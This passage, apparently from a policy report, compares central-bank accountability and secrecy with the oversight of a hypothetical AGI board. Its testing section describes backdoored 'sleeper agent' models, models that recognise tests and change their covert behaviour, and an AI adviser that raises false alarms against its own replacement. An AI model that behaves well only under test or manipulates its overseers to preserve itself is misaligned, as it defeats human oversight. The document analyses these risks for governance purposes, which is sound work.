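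Markets can react much less to a more serious attack. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, a move the former Fed chair Janet Yellen called "profoundly dangerous". *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?* reports that the yield on thirty-year government bonds rose only three basis points the next day and that share prices went up. Semafor's *Dollar slips and yields rise after Trump’s move to fire Fed’s Cook* (2025) quotes a *Financial Times* editor who thought the reaction "preposterously sanguine". Investors may have expected the courts to stop him. But Eichengreen, Viswanath-Natraj and colleagues (2025) found in *Under Pressure?* that users of the betting site Polymarket who believed Trump would fire the Fed's chair also expected lower interest rates than other users did.

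An AGI board would have no comparable market warning. The share price of a privately owned project reflects expected profits, so it might well rise if a government overrode a cautious board. Markets are also poor at pricing a catastrophe that would close them, because no one could collect on a bet that it would happen. Bets on smaller questions, such as whether a particular model will cause a serious incident within a year, might work. But traders would need to know a lot about the model, and a secretive project would not share that information.

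### When success means that nothing happens

Central banks try to prevent financial crises as well as set interest rates, and crisis prevention is the better comparison for most of an AGI board's work. Feedback on it is much worse than feedback on interest rates. In *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking* (2026), a speech at Columbia University, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey argued that economists have paid surprisingly little attention to what independence means for crisis prevention.

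The case for delegating financial stability is in principle the same as for monetary policy, because a government that wants a stable financial system is still tempted to relax standards and let lending grow. But Bailey calls this delegation "a less robust contract". A legislature can set a single number as its inflation target, but financial stability has no comparable target, and success comes "when nothing happens". It is also hard to say where acceptable risk ends and instability begins.

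The political pressure also differs, because a rate change affects everybody a little, while a rule about bank capital imposes costs on particular firms, which then lobby against it. Bailey finds the challenge to independence strongest where a central bank regulates individual firms. Other government departments also take an interest, because financial stability affects growth and overlaps with subjects such as cyber security. Changing the rules sometimes requires new legislation, so the central bank has to work closely with the government it is supposed to be independent of.

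This pressure grows as the last crisis recedes, although quiet years are the best time to build defences. Bailey likes to quote the economist Hyman Minsky, who warned that people tend to believe a new era has arrived. After one such speech, somebody asked Bailey whether it was time to retire Minsky, and Bailey took the question as proof of Minsky's point. In *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), a speech he gave in September, he added that some critics think central banks are too close to the financial industry, while the industry complains of too much regulation. He rightly refused to treat criticism from both sides as proof that the central bank is correct.

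His suggested remedy is to give both tasks one purpose, protecting the value of money. Monetary policy protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability policy ensures that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. This explains why central banks regulate banks, but it doesn't help much in measuring how well they do it, because deposits almost always keep their full value until a bank is about to fail.

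An AGI board would have nearly all of these problems. It would regulate one powerful organisation, other parts of government would want a say, and the only visible result of a wise refusal would be a delay. After several years without a disaster, the project's managers would say that the board was too strict. They might be right, but those years would look the same if the board had prevented a disaster.

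Financial regulators deal with the lack of visible results by running stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The tests are useful only if that recession is severe enough. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

An AGI board could run drills, such as timing how long staff take to shut down a model in every data centre, or having outside testers try to steal the weights and counting how often the guards notice. A legislature could set targets for these drills and require the project to publish an open letter when it misses one, as the Bank of England must when inflation strays too far from its target. The results would give outsiders something to judge every few months, which a mandate to "prevent catastrophe" does not, though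 meeting the targets would not prove that the models were safe.

### How reliable the tests are

Most of the evidence before a deployment decision comes from tests of the model itself, and some faults are very hard to find this way. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers knew about the fault because they had put it there, but a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong.

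More generally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. An international scientific assessment, whose summary appears in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), warns that some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. There is also experimental evidence that this recognition causes the change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced the thought that it was being tested.

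This makes a pass much weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, a system had a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and testing caught half of all unsafe systems without false alarms. A pass lowered the chance that the system was unsafe to 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. Suppose that three in five unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well in it. The test then catches only a fifth of all unsafe systems, and a pass lowers the chance only to 0.08/0.98, or about 8 per cent. Recognising a test takes skill, so tests may lose their value just as models become capable enough to do serious harm.

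Developers have started to measure the problem. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a second AI model read the answers of a new model called Beam and counted how often Beam wrote that it was in a test. Beam did so about as often in most of the safety tests as in real use. The exception was a set of tests in which users try to talk the model out of its safeguards, where the developer expected more such remarks and thought they might even help. The similar rates suggest that most of the tests were not obviously artificial, but the method would miss any case where Beam recognised a test without mentioning it.

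Another approach is to make the test as much like real use as possible. Companies usually choose test questions because they are difficult or malicious, so the results may be a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model on situations taken from real use. This generally predicted behaviour after release better than traditional tests did, and it removed most of the clues a model could use to recognise a test.

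An AGI board should find this useful, because it can compare what staff predicted before release with what happened afterwards, much as Bernanke did with inflation forecasts. The method works best for common problems in familiar uses, because records of past use contain few examples of rare disasters and none of what people will do with an ability no earlier model had. The paper still calls traditional tests crucial for rare, severe risks, and describes its results for models that make heavy use of other software as promising but not settled.

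### Late harm and fast events

After release, some faults show up quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did, but others may take years. A model that writes code for a power company could introduce a weakness that nobody exploits until the project has replaced the model twice. Investigators would have to work out whether the fault came from the model, the engineer who approved the code, or a later change. A central bank also faces a long delay, but it knows roughly how long and which figures to watch. An AGI board would often know neither, so a year without complaints would be much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

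Other events may move too fast for the board. Eight meetings a year leave about six and a half weeks between them. If AI systems took over most AI research and made it six times faster, those weeks would contain about nine months of progress at today's rate. Central banks can act between scheduled meetings, as the Fed did twice in March 2020, but everybody could see that emergency. The people running an AGI project might not notice an emergency in time to call a meeting.

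This favours Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints over a fixed calendar, because the project can't take the next step until the board has voted. Checkpoints don't help when a model that is already running causes harm within minutes, so staff need authority to switch it off without asking the board first.

### If the overseers cannot judge

Slow and unclear results make it harder to hold central banks accountable, but not impossible. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why, and argues that the explanation would not hold for a superintelligence. Like this report, it divides accountability into information, justification and consequences.

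At a central bank, these parts work as separate checks. If the bank publishes little, legislators can still ask it hard questions and choose somebody else when the governor's term ends. Rost points out that all three checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If an institution is far more capable than its overseers, the three checks fail together, because the overseers can't interpret what it publishes, tell a good justification from a bad one, or know when to impose consequences.

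Rost may make central banks sound a little easier to oversee than they are. Legislators and their staff can assess whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, as he says, but they can't easily assess whether its decisions were the reason. For that they rely on the many outside economists who can. This supports his main point, because those economists are useful only as long as they understand monetary policy about as well as the central bank does.

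*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost's companion paper, looks for early signs of the same trouble in six existing arrangements, from software that advises judges on sentencing to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Disclosure would largely solve the problem with the sentencing software, a simple statistical model that its owner keeps secret, but not the problem with a model that changes its behaviour during tests. However, Rost rated all the cases himself, and he concedes that six cases can't show whether oversight fails because the systems are more capable or because the institutions happen to be weaker. The voluntary commitments, for example, are weak mainly because companies designed them that way.

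Rost's argument concerns an AI system that itself holds a limited share of government power. If a dominant AGI project has a human board, legislators can question its members in ordinary language and replace them. Rost notes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the official is not a person. Board members also have careers and reputations to lose. His argument does not apply as long as people make the decisions and understand the reasons for them.

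It starts to apply when the board depends on AI to judge whether a new system is safe. Suppose the project's best model reviews its successor and reports no danger, and no human expert can follow the analysis. The three checks on the board would still exist in law, but they would do little good. The board could publish the report, but nobody outside could assess it. If asked to justify its approval, the board could say only that it trusted the model. The legislature could dismiss the members, but their replacements would depend on the same advice.

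How much an AI adviser would help the board depends on whether people can check its advice more easily than they could produce it. If the adviser finds a weakness in a security system, engineers can try the attack and see whether it works. If it reports that a model has no hidden aims, they have no similar test. The board could test the adviser by having staff plant known faults in a set of models and counting how many it finds. An adviser that found 18 of 20 would deserve more trust than one that found 5, although it might recognise the test, and real faults might be harder to find than planted ones. Asking a second AI system would help less than it seems, because in a dominant project the best systems probably all come from the same developers and the same data.

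A board in this position could postpone a decision because of an AI adviser's warning, but never make one on the adviser's approval alone. A mistaken warning usually causes some delay, while a mistaken reassurance could do permanent harm. However, an adviser with aims of its own could exploit this rule by raising false alarms about the model or round of retraining that would replace it.

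## Public decisions and secret decisions

Outside economists can check a central bank's work only because the bank publishes so much of it. The Fed announces each rate decision and the votes immediately, then publishes minutes after three weeks and word-for-word transcripts after about five years. According to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*, the five-year delay helps members speak candidly. The Bank of England waits eight years to publish its transcripts, the Bank of Japan ten and the European Central Bank twenty.

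The law requires little of this. Under the Federal Reserve Act, the committee must record its votes and reasons and include them in an annual report to Congress. The rest is practice, which a chair can change. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, thinks financial markets rely too much on guidance from the Fed. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the statement after his first meeting had 132 words, down from 341 in April, and no longer hinted at future decisions. Warsh also plans to reduce the number of meetings on interest rates from eight a year to seven in 2027 and six in 2028 (Gerlach, 2026, *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*).

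Investors notice at once when the Fed tells them less. An AGI board could cut back its disclosures while attracting much less attention, so the law should set the minimum it must disclose.

### How publicity changes a debate

Economists know something about how publicity affects a committee because the Fed's rules changed suddenly. From 1976, Fed staff recorded the rate committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and they kept the typed transcripts without most members knowing. In October 1993, under pressure from the chairman of the House Banking Committee, Alan Greenspan told Congress that 17 years of transcripts existed. The committee then agreed to publish them after five years, so members who had believed that no outsider would ever read their words now knew that outsiders would.

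Greenspan had warned Congress that committee members test new ideas in private and reject many of them, and that publicity would stifle this. Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested his claim in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. In their model, members care about their future careers, so one who doubts the majority view may keep quiet if outsiders will read the discussion. Formal votes against the chair are rare at the Fed and miss a good deal of disagreement, so Meade and Stasavage used the transcripts to record whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members did so less often after 1993.

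Comparing earlier and later years can't fully separate the effect of publicity from other changes. Greenspan's reputation was growing, for example, and members may have deferred to him more for that reason. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) dealt with this by comparing new members with experienced ones. Both groups lived through the same changes, but newcomers had more need to build a reputation and should have responded more strongly to publicity. To measure what each member talked about, the paper used software that sorts the words in a text into topics.

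Newcomers did respond more strongly. They covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy, as people do when they have prepared carefully, but they joined in less when it went on to discuss what to do. Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others said later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss of open argument.

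The result is encouraging for an AGI board that has to meet in secret, because newcomers prepared better even though publication was still five years away. But delayed publication works only if members believe it will happen. If a board's decisions could give the project or its government lasting power over everybody else, members may doubt that anyone will be able to insist on publication. Five years is also too long if the most important decisions fall within three or four. The board could instead remove passages that would help an attacker and publish each transcript two years after the meeting, or when the project retires the model concerned if that comes sooner. The Fed already deletes a very small amount of confidential information from its transcripts.

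The loss of open argument is more worrying for an AGI board than for the Fed, whose members can correct a mistake at a later meeting. Research summarised by the University of Texas at Austin (2025) finds that a change in the Fed chair's preferred rate passes almost one for one into the committee's decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Members who dislike arguing on the record can also settle matters privately before the meeting. This gives AGI board members another reason to write down their judgments before any discussion, since the transcript would then show who changed sides.

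### The Bank of England's secret loans

Central banks keep some decisions secret even from most of their own directors. In October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, the Bank of England lent to two of Britain's largest banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), without telling the public. A year earlier, news that it was supporting Northern Rock, a much smaller bank, had led depositors to queue in the street to withdraw their savings.

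*Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012) describes the loans. HBOS first borrowed on 1 October and RBS on 7 October. The Bank lent them mainly Treasury bills, short-term government debt that they could easily exchange for cash, and took mortgages and other loans as security. The total peaked on 17 October, at £61.5 billion according to Plenderleith and £61.6 billion according to HousingWire's report when the Bank finally disclosed the loans.

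The loans were easier to hide because the Bank swapped Treasury bills for mortgages. A cash loan would have shown up in its weekly accounts. Hundreds of billions of pounds were also moving through other support schemes, so two banks with a few more Treasury bills than usual attracted no attention.

| Who | When they learned of the loans | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The Chancellor (the finance minister) | Before the lending | Refuse it |
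| Three of the Bank's 16 non-executive directors | October 2008 | Question the terms and the risk |
| The Bank's external auditors | February 2009 | Check the accounts |
| The directors' audit committee | May 2009 | Approve the annual report |
| The other directors | November 2009 | Nothing, since the banks had repaid |
| The chairs of two parliamentary committees | The Chancellor chose not to tell them at the time | Nothing |

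A 1997 agreement barred the Bank from making such loans on its own authority, so its governor obtained the Chancellor's consent. The three directors met five times that month. They could not stop the lending, but they became uneasy about its size and helped ensure that the Bank asked the Treasury to share the risk. From 14 October the Treasury guaranteed any lending above the level already reached. The National Audit Office (2009) put this guarantee at £18 billion. The guarantee covered only 12 per cent of the Bank's exposure over the life of the loans.

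Some members of the committee that sets interest rates also did not know. The committee cut rates by half a percentage point on 8 October and by a further four points over the next five meetings. Plenderleith doubts that the missing information changed these decisions, because the government announced a rescue of the whole banking system on the day of the first cut.

Members of Parliament were angrier about the guarantee than about the loans. A government that takes on a possible liability must tell Parliament, and if the matter is confidential it can tell the chairs of two committees in private. Nobody told the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, and the committee concluded that there was "no excuse for flouting Parliamentary procedure", as Mortgage Solutions (2010) reported. The Treasury Committee was more sympathetic. It understood why ministers wanted absolute secrecy, according to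 the UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010), but thought they had been too ready to assume that the notice had to be in writing, when the Chancellor could have told the two chairs in person.

The Bank disclosed the loans on 24 November 2009, almost 14 months after the first one and ten months after the last repayment, and markets hardly reacted. The Bank had considered disclosing them in September and October but decided that it was still too risky. It acted in November partly because the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, planned to describe the loans in a report due on 4 December.

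Plenderleith concluded that the Bank was right to keep the loans secret and that the delay was reasonable. Both banks repaid in full, and the public made about £175 million. He says nobody he interviewed disagreed about the secrecy, but he spoke mainly to people who took part and had been a senior official at the Bank himself. His most useful criticism is that the Bank had no regular procedure for deciding when to disclose. The Treasury has since agreed that whenever it guarantees such loans, the Chancellor will tell the two chairs at the time and discuss with the governor every three months whether to tell the public.

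The review's favourable verdict leaves out the shareholders of Lloyds TSB, who voted on 19 November 2008 to buy HBOS. Nobody had told them about HBOS's secret borrowing, which had peaked at £25.4 billion six days earlier. Some of them later sued, and in *Sharp v Blank* (2019) a High Court judge held that Lloyds' directors should have disclosed the emergency support. The shareholders still lost, because they could not prove that disclosure would have changed the result of the vote. HBOS repaid its loans within two months of the vote, but the shareholders could not undo the merger.

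### What Congress changed in 2010

The United States dealt with the same problem by statute. Since 1932, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act has let the Fed lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In September 2008 the Fed used it to save the insurer AIG from bankruptcy, and many people objected that unelected officials had chosen which company to rescue. The Fed also fought to keep its borrowers' names secret. The news company Bloomberg had asked for the names and amounts of loans made in spring 2008, and in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Fed could not withhold them.

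A few months later, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the Treasury secretary to approve any emergency programme before the Fed starts it, and bars programmes designed to rescue a single company. The current text of section 13(3), as published by the Federal Reserve, also requires the Fed to report to two congressional committees within seven days of each authorisation. The report must justify the lending and give the recipients, amounts and terms, and the Fed must provide updates every 30 days. Under the version of the law on GovInfo, the Fed's chair can ask in writing for the names and amounts to stay confidential, in which case only the committees' chairs and senior opposition members see them.

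The Federal Reserve's *Is the Fed's emergency lending audited by the Congress?* explains that the public learns the details of an emergency lending programme one year after it ends. Congress's auditors can examine the programme in the meantime, but the details are exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests like Bloomberg's until they are released. Congress asked the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General to study the exemption, and the office's *No Changes Recommended to Freedom of Information Act Exemption* (2013) advised keeping it.

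The Treasury has used its power to withhold approval. In November 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, refused to extend several of the Fed's pandemic lending programmes beyond the end of the year. The Fed said publicly that it would prefer to keep them, but they closed.

Democracies do not always give central banks less independence over secret decisions. The Fed keeps the names of banks that take its ordinary loans confidential for about two years (Federal Reserve, 2020), yet it does not need the Treasury's approval for each loan. It makes these loans all the time, on terms published in advance. The loans that need outside consent are rare, large and not covered by the published terms, so the public has no rule for judging them afterwards.

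An AGI project could divide its confidential decisions in the same way. The board alone could approve a routine extension of a model's access, under criteria it has already published. A decision that fits no published criterion, such as letting a model design its successor for the first time, would also need the consent of someone outside the project.

### Why loans are the easier case

Emergency loans have features that make secrecy safer. The lender can lose no more than it has lent, it holds collateral, and the loan has an end date. The reason for secrecy also disappears once depositors are calm, so officials have little excuse for hiding the loan forever. Even if the Bank had misjudged HBOS and RBS, Parliament could have learned of the losses a year later, dismissed whoever was responsible and raised taxes to cover them.

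A secret decision about AGI may have none of these limits. Nobody can put an upper limit on the harm from a model that escapes its developers' control. A method for building such a model is dangerous while it is secret and may be more dangerous once it is public, so there may never be a safe time to disclose it. If the decision is irreversible, later disclosure lets the public assign blame but not correct the mistake. An AGI board therefore needs outside consent before a secret decision even more than a central bank does, and it can rely much less on disclosure afterwards.

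Who gives consent also matters more for an AGI project than for a central bank. A finance minister who approves an emergency loan puts the government's own money at risk and so has reason to be careful, but a president who approves the secret use of AGI against a rival might gain enormously from it. Consent from the executive alone would then be a poor check, so a legislator, a judge or, in an international project, a partner government would have to agree too.

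### What outsiders learn about internal use

Several companies already use models internally before releasing them, and California's SB 53 now covers some of this use. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public can't see them. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

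New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. But the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. A dominant project that never sold its best model could argue that most of the Act did not apply to it.

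None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before internal deployment. They also require less disclosure than the American rules on emergency lending, under which the Fed must tell Congress within a week who borrowed, how much and why. California may wait three months for a company's summary of its own assessment. If AI had made research six times faster, those three months would bring as much progress as a year and a half at today's rate.

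Outsiders sometimes learn more because something goes wrong. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later published an account of the incident and admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. Hugging Face had good reason to seek an explanation, but no outsider would have a reason to ask about an accident that damaged only the developer's own systems.

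### Announcing a secret without revealing it

A project can tell the public some things and withhold others. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

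Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped researchers without helping criminals, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

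The partial announcement still gave the public enough information to act. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. A bank can switch to these standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The two companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

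Outsiders could not judge how worried to be. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling the flaws "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had no evidence to help reconcile them. Bitcoin owners could not find out whether the signatures that protect their money were affected. Hostile governments also learned from the announcement that there were flaws to find, which would help them decide whether to look.

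The law professor David Pozen calls a secret deep when outsiders do not know that officials are hiding anything, and shallow when they know that a secret exists but not what it is (*Deep Secrecy*, 2010). The loans to HBOS and RBS were a deep secret for over a year. The December announcement turned a deep secret into a shallow one. People can object to a shallow secret, ask a court to examine it or demand to know when it will end.

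Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) sets a test for when a democracy can accept secrecy. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies they want would fail if everybody knew the details. Thompson considers two partial solutions: officials can disclose a decision later, or they can reveal its outline and withhold the rest. Neither is enough by itself, because officials could keep postponing disclosure or describe the outline misleadingly. Thompson therefore argues that a secret is legitimate only if the decision to keep such things secret is itself public, so that citizens and their representatives can debate it. For example, everybody knows that tax authorities select some returns for closer inspection, and a legislature can debate whether they should, but the method of selection stays secret because cheats would exploit it.

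The Dodd-Frank rules pass Thompson's test easily. Anyone can read what the Fed may keep confidential, which legislators will be told, and when the public will find out. Britain in 2008 had a public convention of telling the two committee chairs, but the Chancellor set it aside without telling anyone outside. The new British procedure comes much closer to passing.

The December announcement is harder to judge. The public knows that the companies are keeping a secret. But no public rule determined what they would withhold, no date has been set for reviewing that choice, and their statement mentions no legislator or court. The US government has a published procedure for software flaws that its own agencies find, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A board from several agencies decides whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. If the board keeps a flaw,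 it must reconsider that decision every year. A dominant AGI project would probably make many such discoveries and should have a comparable rule before it makes them. The rule must also be specific, because a public rule that allowed secrecy "whenever security requires it" would not restrain anybody.

### Overseers with security clearance

Somebody independent still has to check that the project follows the rule. The United States has long done this with its intelligence agencies. In 1975 and 1976, congressional investigators uncovered assassination plots and illegal spying on Americans, and both houses then set up permanent intelligence committees. The president must approve every covert action in writing and report it to these committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can report only to the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in each house and the senior member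 of each party on each committee.

Officials often object that each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. Suppose 200 people in an AGI project know a secret, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the project also tells eight legislators, each ten times as likely to leak as a member of staff, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.99⁸, or about 24 per cent. That increase matters, but most of the risk existed before the legislators were told. The objection is much stronger for a secret that only five people know, because the legislators would then account for most of the risk.

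Legislators cleared to oversee secret programmes have a mixed record at best. In July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a programme in which the NSA monitored communications without warrants. Rockefeller sent Cheney a handwritten letter the same day, saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not properly evaluate what he had heard because he could not consult his staff or outside experts. He put a copy in a safe. The programme continued, and the public first read about it in the *New York Times* in December 2005.

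A legislator who understands a programme may be unable to use that knowledge. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not do so "wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so without revealing classified information. Three months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had been collecting the phone records of millions of people.

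Overseers also depend on the agency for information. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information about its interrogation of prisoners, a conclusion the CIA disputed. During the investigation, CIA employees searched computer files that committee staff were using. The CIA's own inspector general found the search improper.

Inspectors general, auditors placed inside government departments, have done better because they can read the files themselves. Judges on a special court approve secret surveillance inside the United States, but they normally hear only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and found 17 significant errors and omissions that the judges had not known about. The inspector general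 then checked 25 other applications and found apparent errors in every one, though most turned out to be minor.

Inspectors can be useful without reading everything. If one in ten of an AGI project's safety cases misstated the test results, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. But inspectors who can be fired for finding problems will be less keen to look for them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

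### What accountability can do in secret

Secrecy damages some of the three parts of accountability more than others. Information can still reach a few people, provided they can inspect the project's records and computers instead of relying on briefings. Justification can also survive, because the board can write down its reasons before it acts, and someone with a technical education and a security clearance can challenge them. Rockefeller's difficulty was partly a staffing problem, and a committee overseeing AGI could employ its own engineers with access to everything its members see.

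Secrecy most weakens the consequences that decision-makers face for their mistakes. When the Fed makes a public mistake, economists criticise it, bond prices move and senators question the chair on television. None of this can happen if nobody outside knows about the decision. Overseers of a secret decision therefore need powers that don't depend on publicity, such as refusing consent, freezing part of the budget or ordering a model's access cut off while they investigate. Briefing a cleared legislator who can only listen may do more harm than good, because the project can later say that Congress knew about the decision.

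Long terms and protection from removal are easier to accept when outsiders can see what a board does with its independence. When the board's decisions are secret, the same protections may shelter a board that has stopped doing its job or has come to share the aims of the people it oversees. The inspector who checks those secret decisions has a better claim to removal protection than the board does. The inspector should also have a legal right to tell a court or a legislative committee when the board breaks its own published rules, even if the project's managers and the president want the violation kept secret.

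## National security and the legal limits of independence

A legal right to defy the president is hardest to use when national security is at stake. Central bankers seldom face this problem, but interest rates help determine what a major war costs, and the Fed has already been through one such war.

### The Fed from 1942 to 1951

The day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Fed announced that it would make sure the government could borrow enough for the war. In April 1942 it agreed to hold the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills at 0.375 per cent, and it also kept the yield on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 per cent. To hold those rates, it had to buy whatever government debt investors would not. It paid with newly created money, so it lost control of the money supply. Federal debt grew from about $50 billion in 1941 to about $270 billion in 1946. At that size, each extra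 percentage point of interest would eventually have cost the government $2.7 billion a year.

Congress did not change the law to achieve this, and the governors kept their long terms and protection from removal. Price controls hid much of the resulting inflation until 1946, when Congress relaxed them. Consumer prices then rose by almost 18 per cent in a year. The Treasury still wanted the limit on bond yields after the war, partly to protect people who had bought bonds during it. If the market yield on a new 20-year bond paying 2.5 per cent rose to 3.5 per cent, its price would fall from 100 to about 86.

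The Korean War intensified the dispute. On 31 January 1951 President Truman summoned the whole rate committee to the White House, and his staff announced that the committee had promised to keep supporting bond prices. Marriner Eccles, a governor and former chair, gave newspapers the committee's record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. On 4 March the Treasury and the Fed announced an agreement called the Accord, which let the Fed stop supporting bond prices and set interest rates for its own purposes again.

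Protection from removal made no difference in 1942, when almost everybody agreed that winning the war mattered more than stable prices. It helped more in 1951, because Truman could not lawfully dismiss Eccles for embarrassing him. The Fed could also point to rising prices, and influential members of Congress supported it. An AGI board that gave way in an emergency would have no measure like inflation to cite when trying to recover its authority. The emergency might also have no clear end, since officials could always argue that a rival country was catching up.

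War can also be a reason to create an independent institution. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how the Continental Congress printed so much money to fight the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless, and George Washington warned of mutiny. Lenders no longer trusted politicians with the power to create money, so in 1781 Congress chartered the Bank of North America, whose directors answered to private shareholders. An insulated AGI board might likewise serve a country's security by reassuring the allies whose cooperation the project needs.

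### Civilian control of nuclear weapons

Early nuclear policy is a closer comparison, because the government itself built the technology and decided how to use it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Atomic Energy Commission owned the factories and the material for the bombs, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left the president in charge of the weapons. The commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president could order it to hand them over to the armed forces. In 1948, Truman refused a military request for custody of the weapons and kept the decision to use them for himself.

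Congress also kept strong powers over the commission. It set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house and its own staff, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could send bills to both houses, which joint committees normally cannot do, and it later gained control over the commission's spending plans. Its members had much more power than the cleared legislators who could only listen to briefings about secret surveillance.

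The decision on the hydrogen bomb tested the arrangement. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The commissioners voted three to two against it. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved it anyway, after a final meeting that lasted about seven minutes. The joint committee was no obstacle, since its chairman, Brien McMahon, had been urging him to go ahead.

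Legal protection let the commissioners give unwelcome advice without losing their jobs, but it did not let them stop the programme. Truman's defenders can say that voters had elected him to make such choices, and that the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. His critics answer that he never tried to negotiate a mutual ban on testing such devices. An AGI board could not count on strong legislative oversight to produce caution, because here a powerful legislative committee wanted to move at least as fast as the president did.

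In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him. Oppenheimer was a consultant with no legal protection against removal, but a president could also have the clearance of a legally protected AGI board member withdrawn. A member without clearance couldn't read classified test results, and American courts have generally refused to second-guess clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A law that protected board members' jobs would also have to protect their access to information.

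Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors but got no authority over the weapons programme. Congress could divide authority this way because reactors and warheads are separate objects. A single AGI model could both answer customers' questions and plan cyberattacks, so a board with authority only over its civilian use would still be making decisions about a weapon.

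### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

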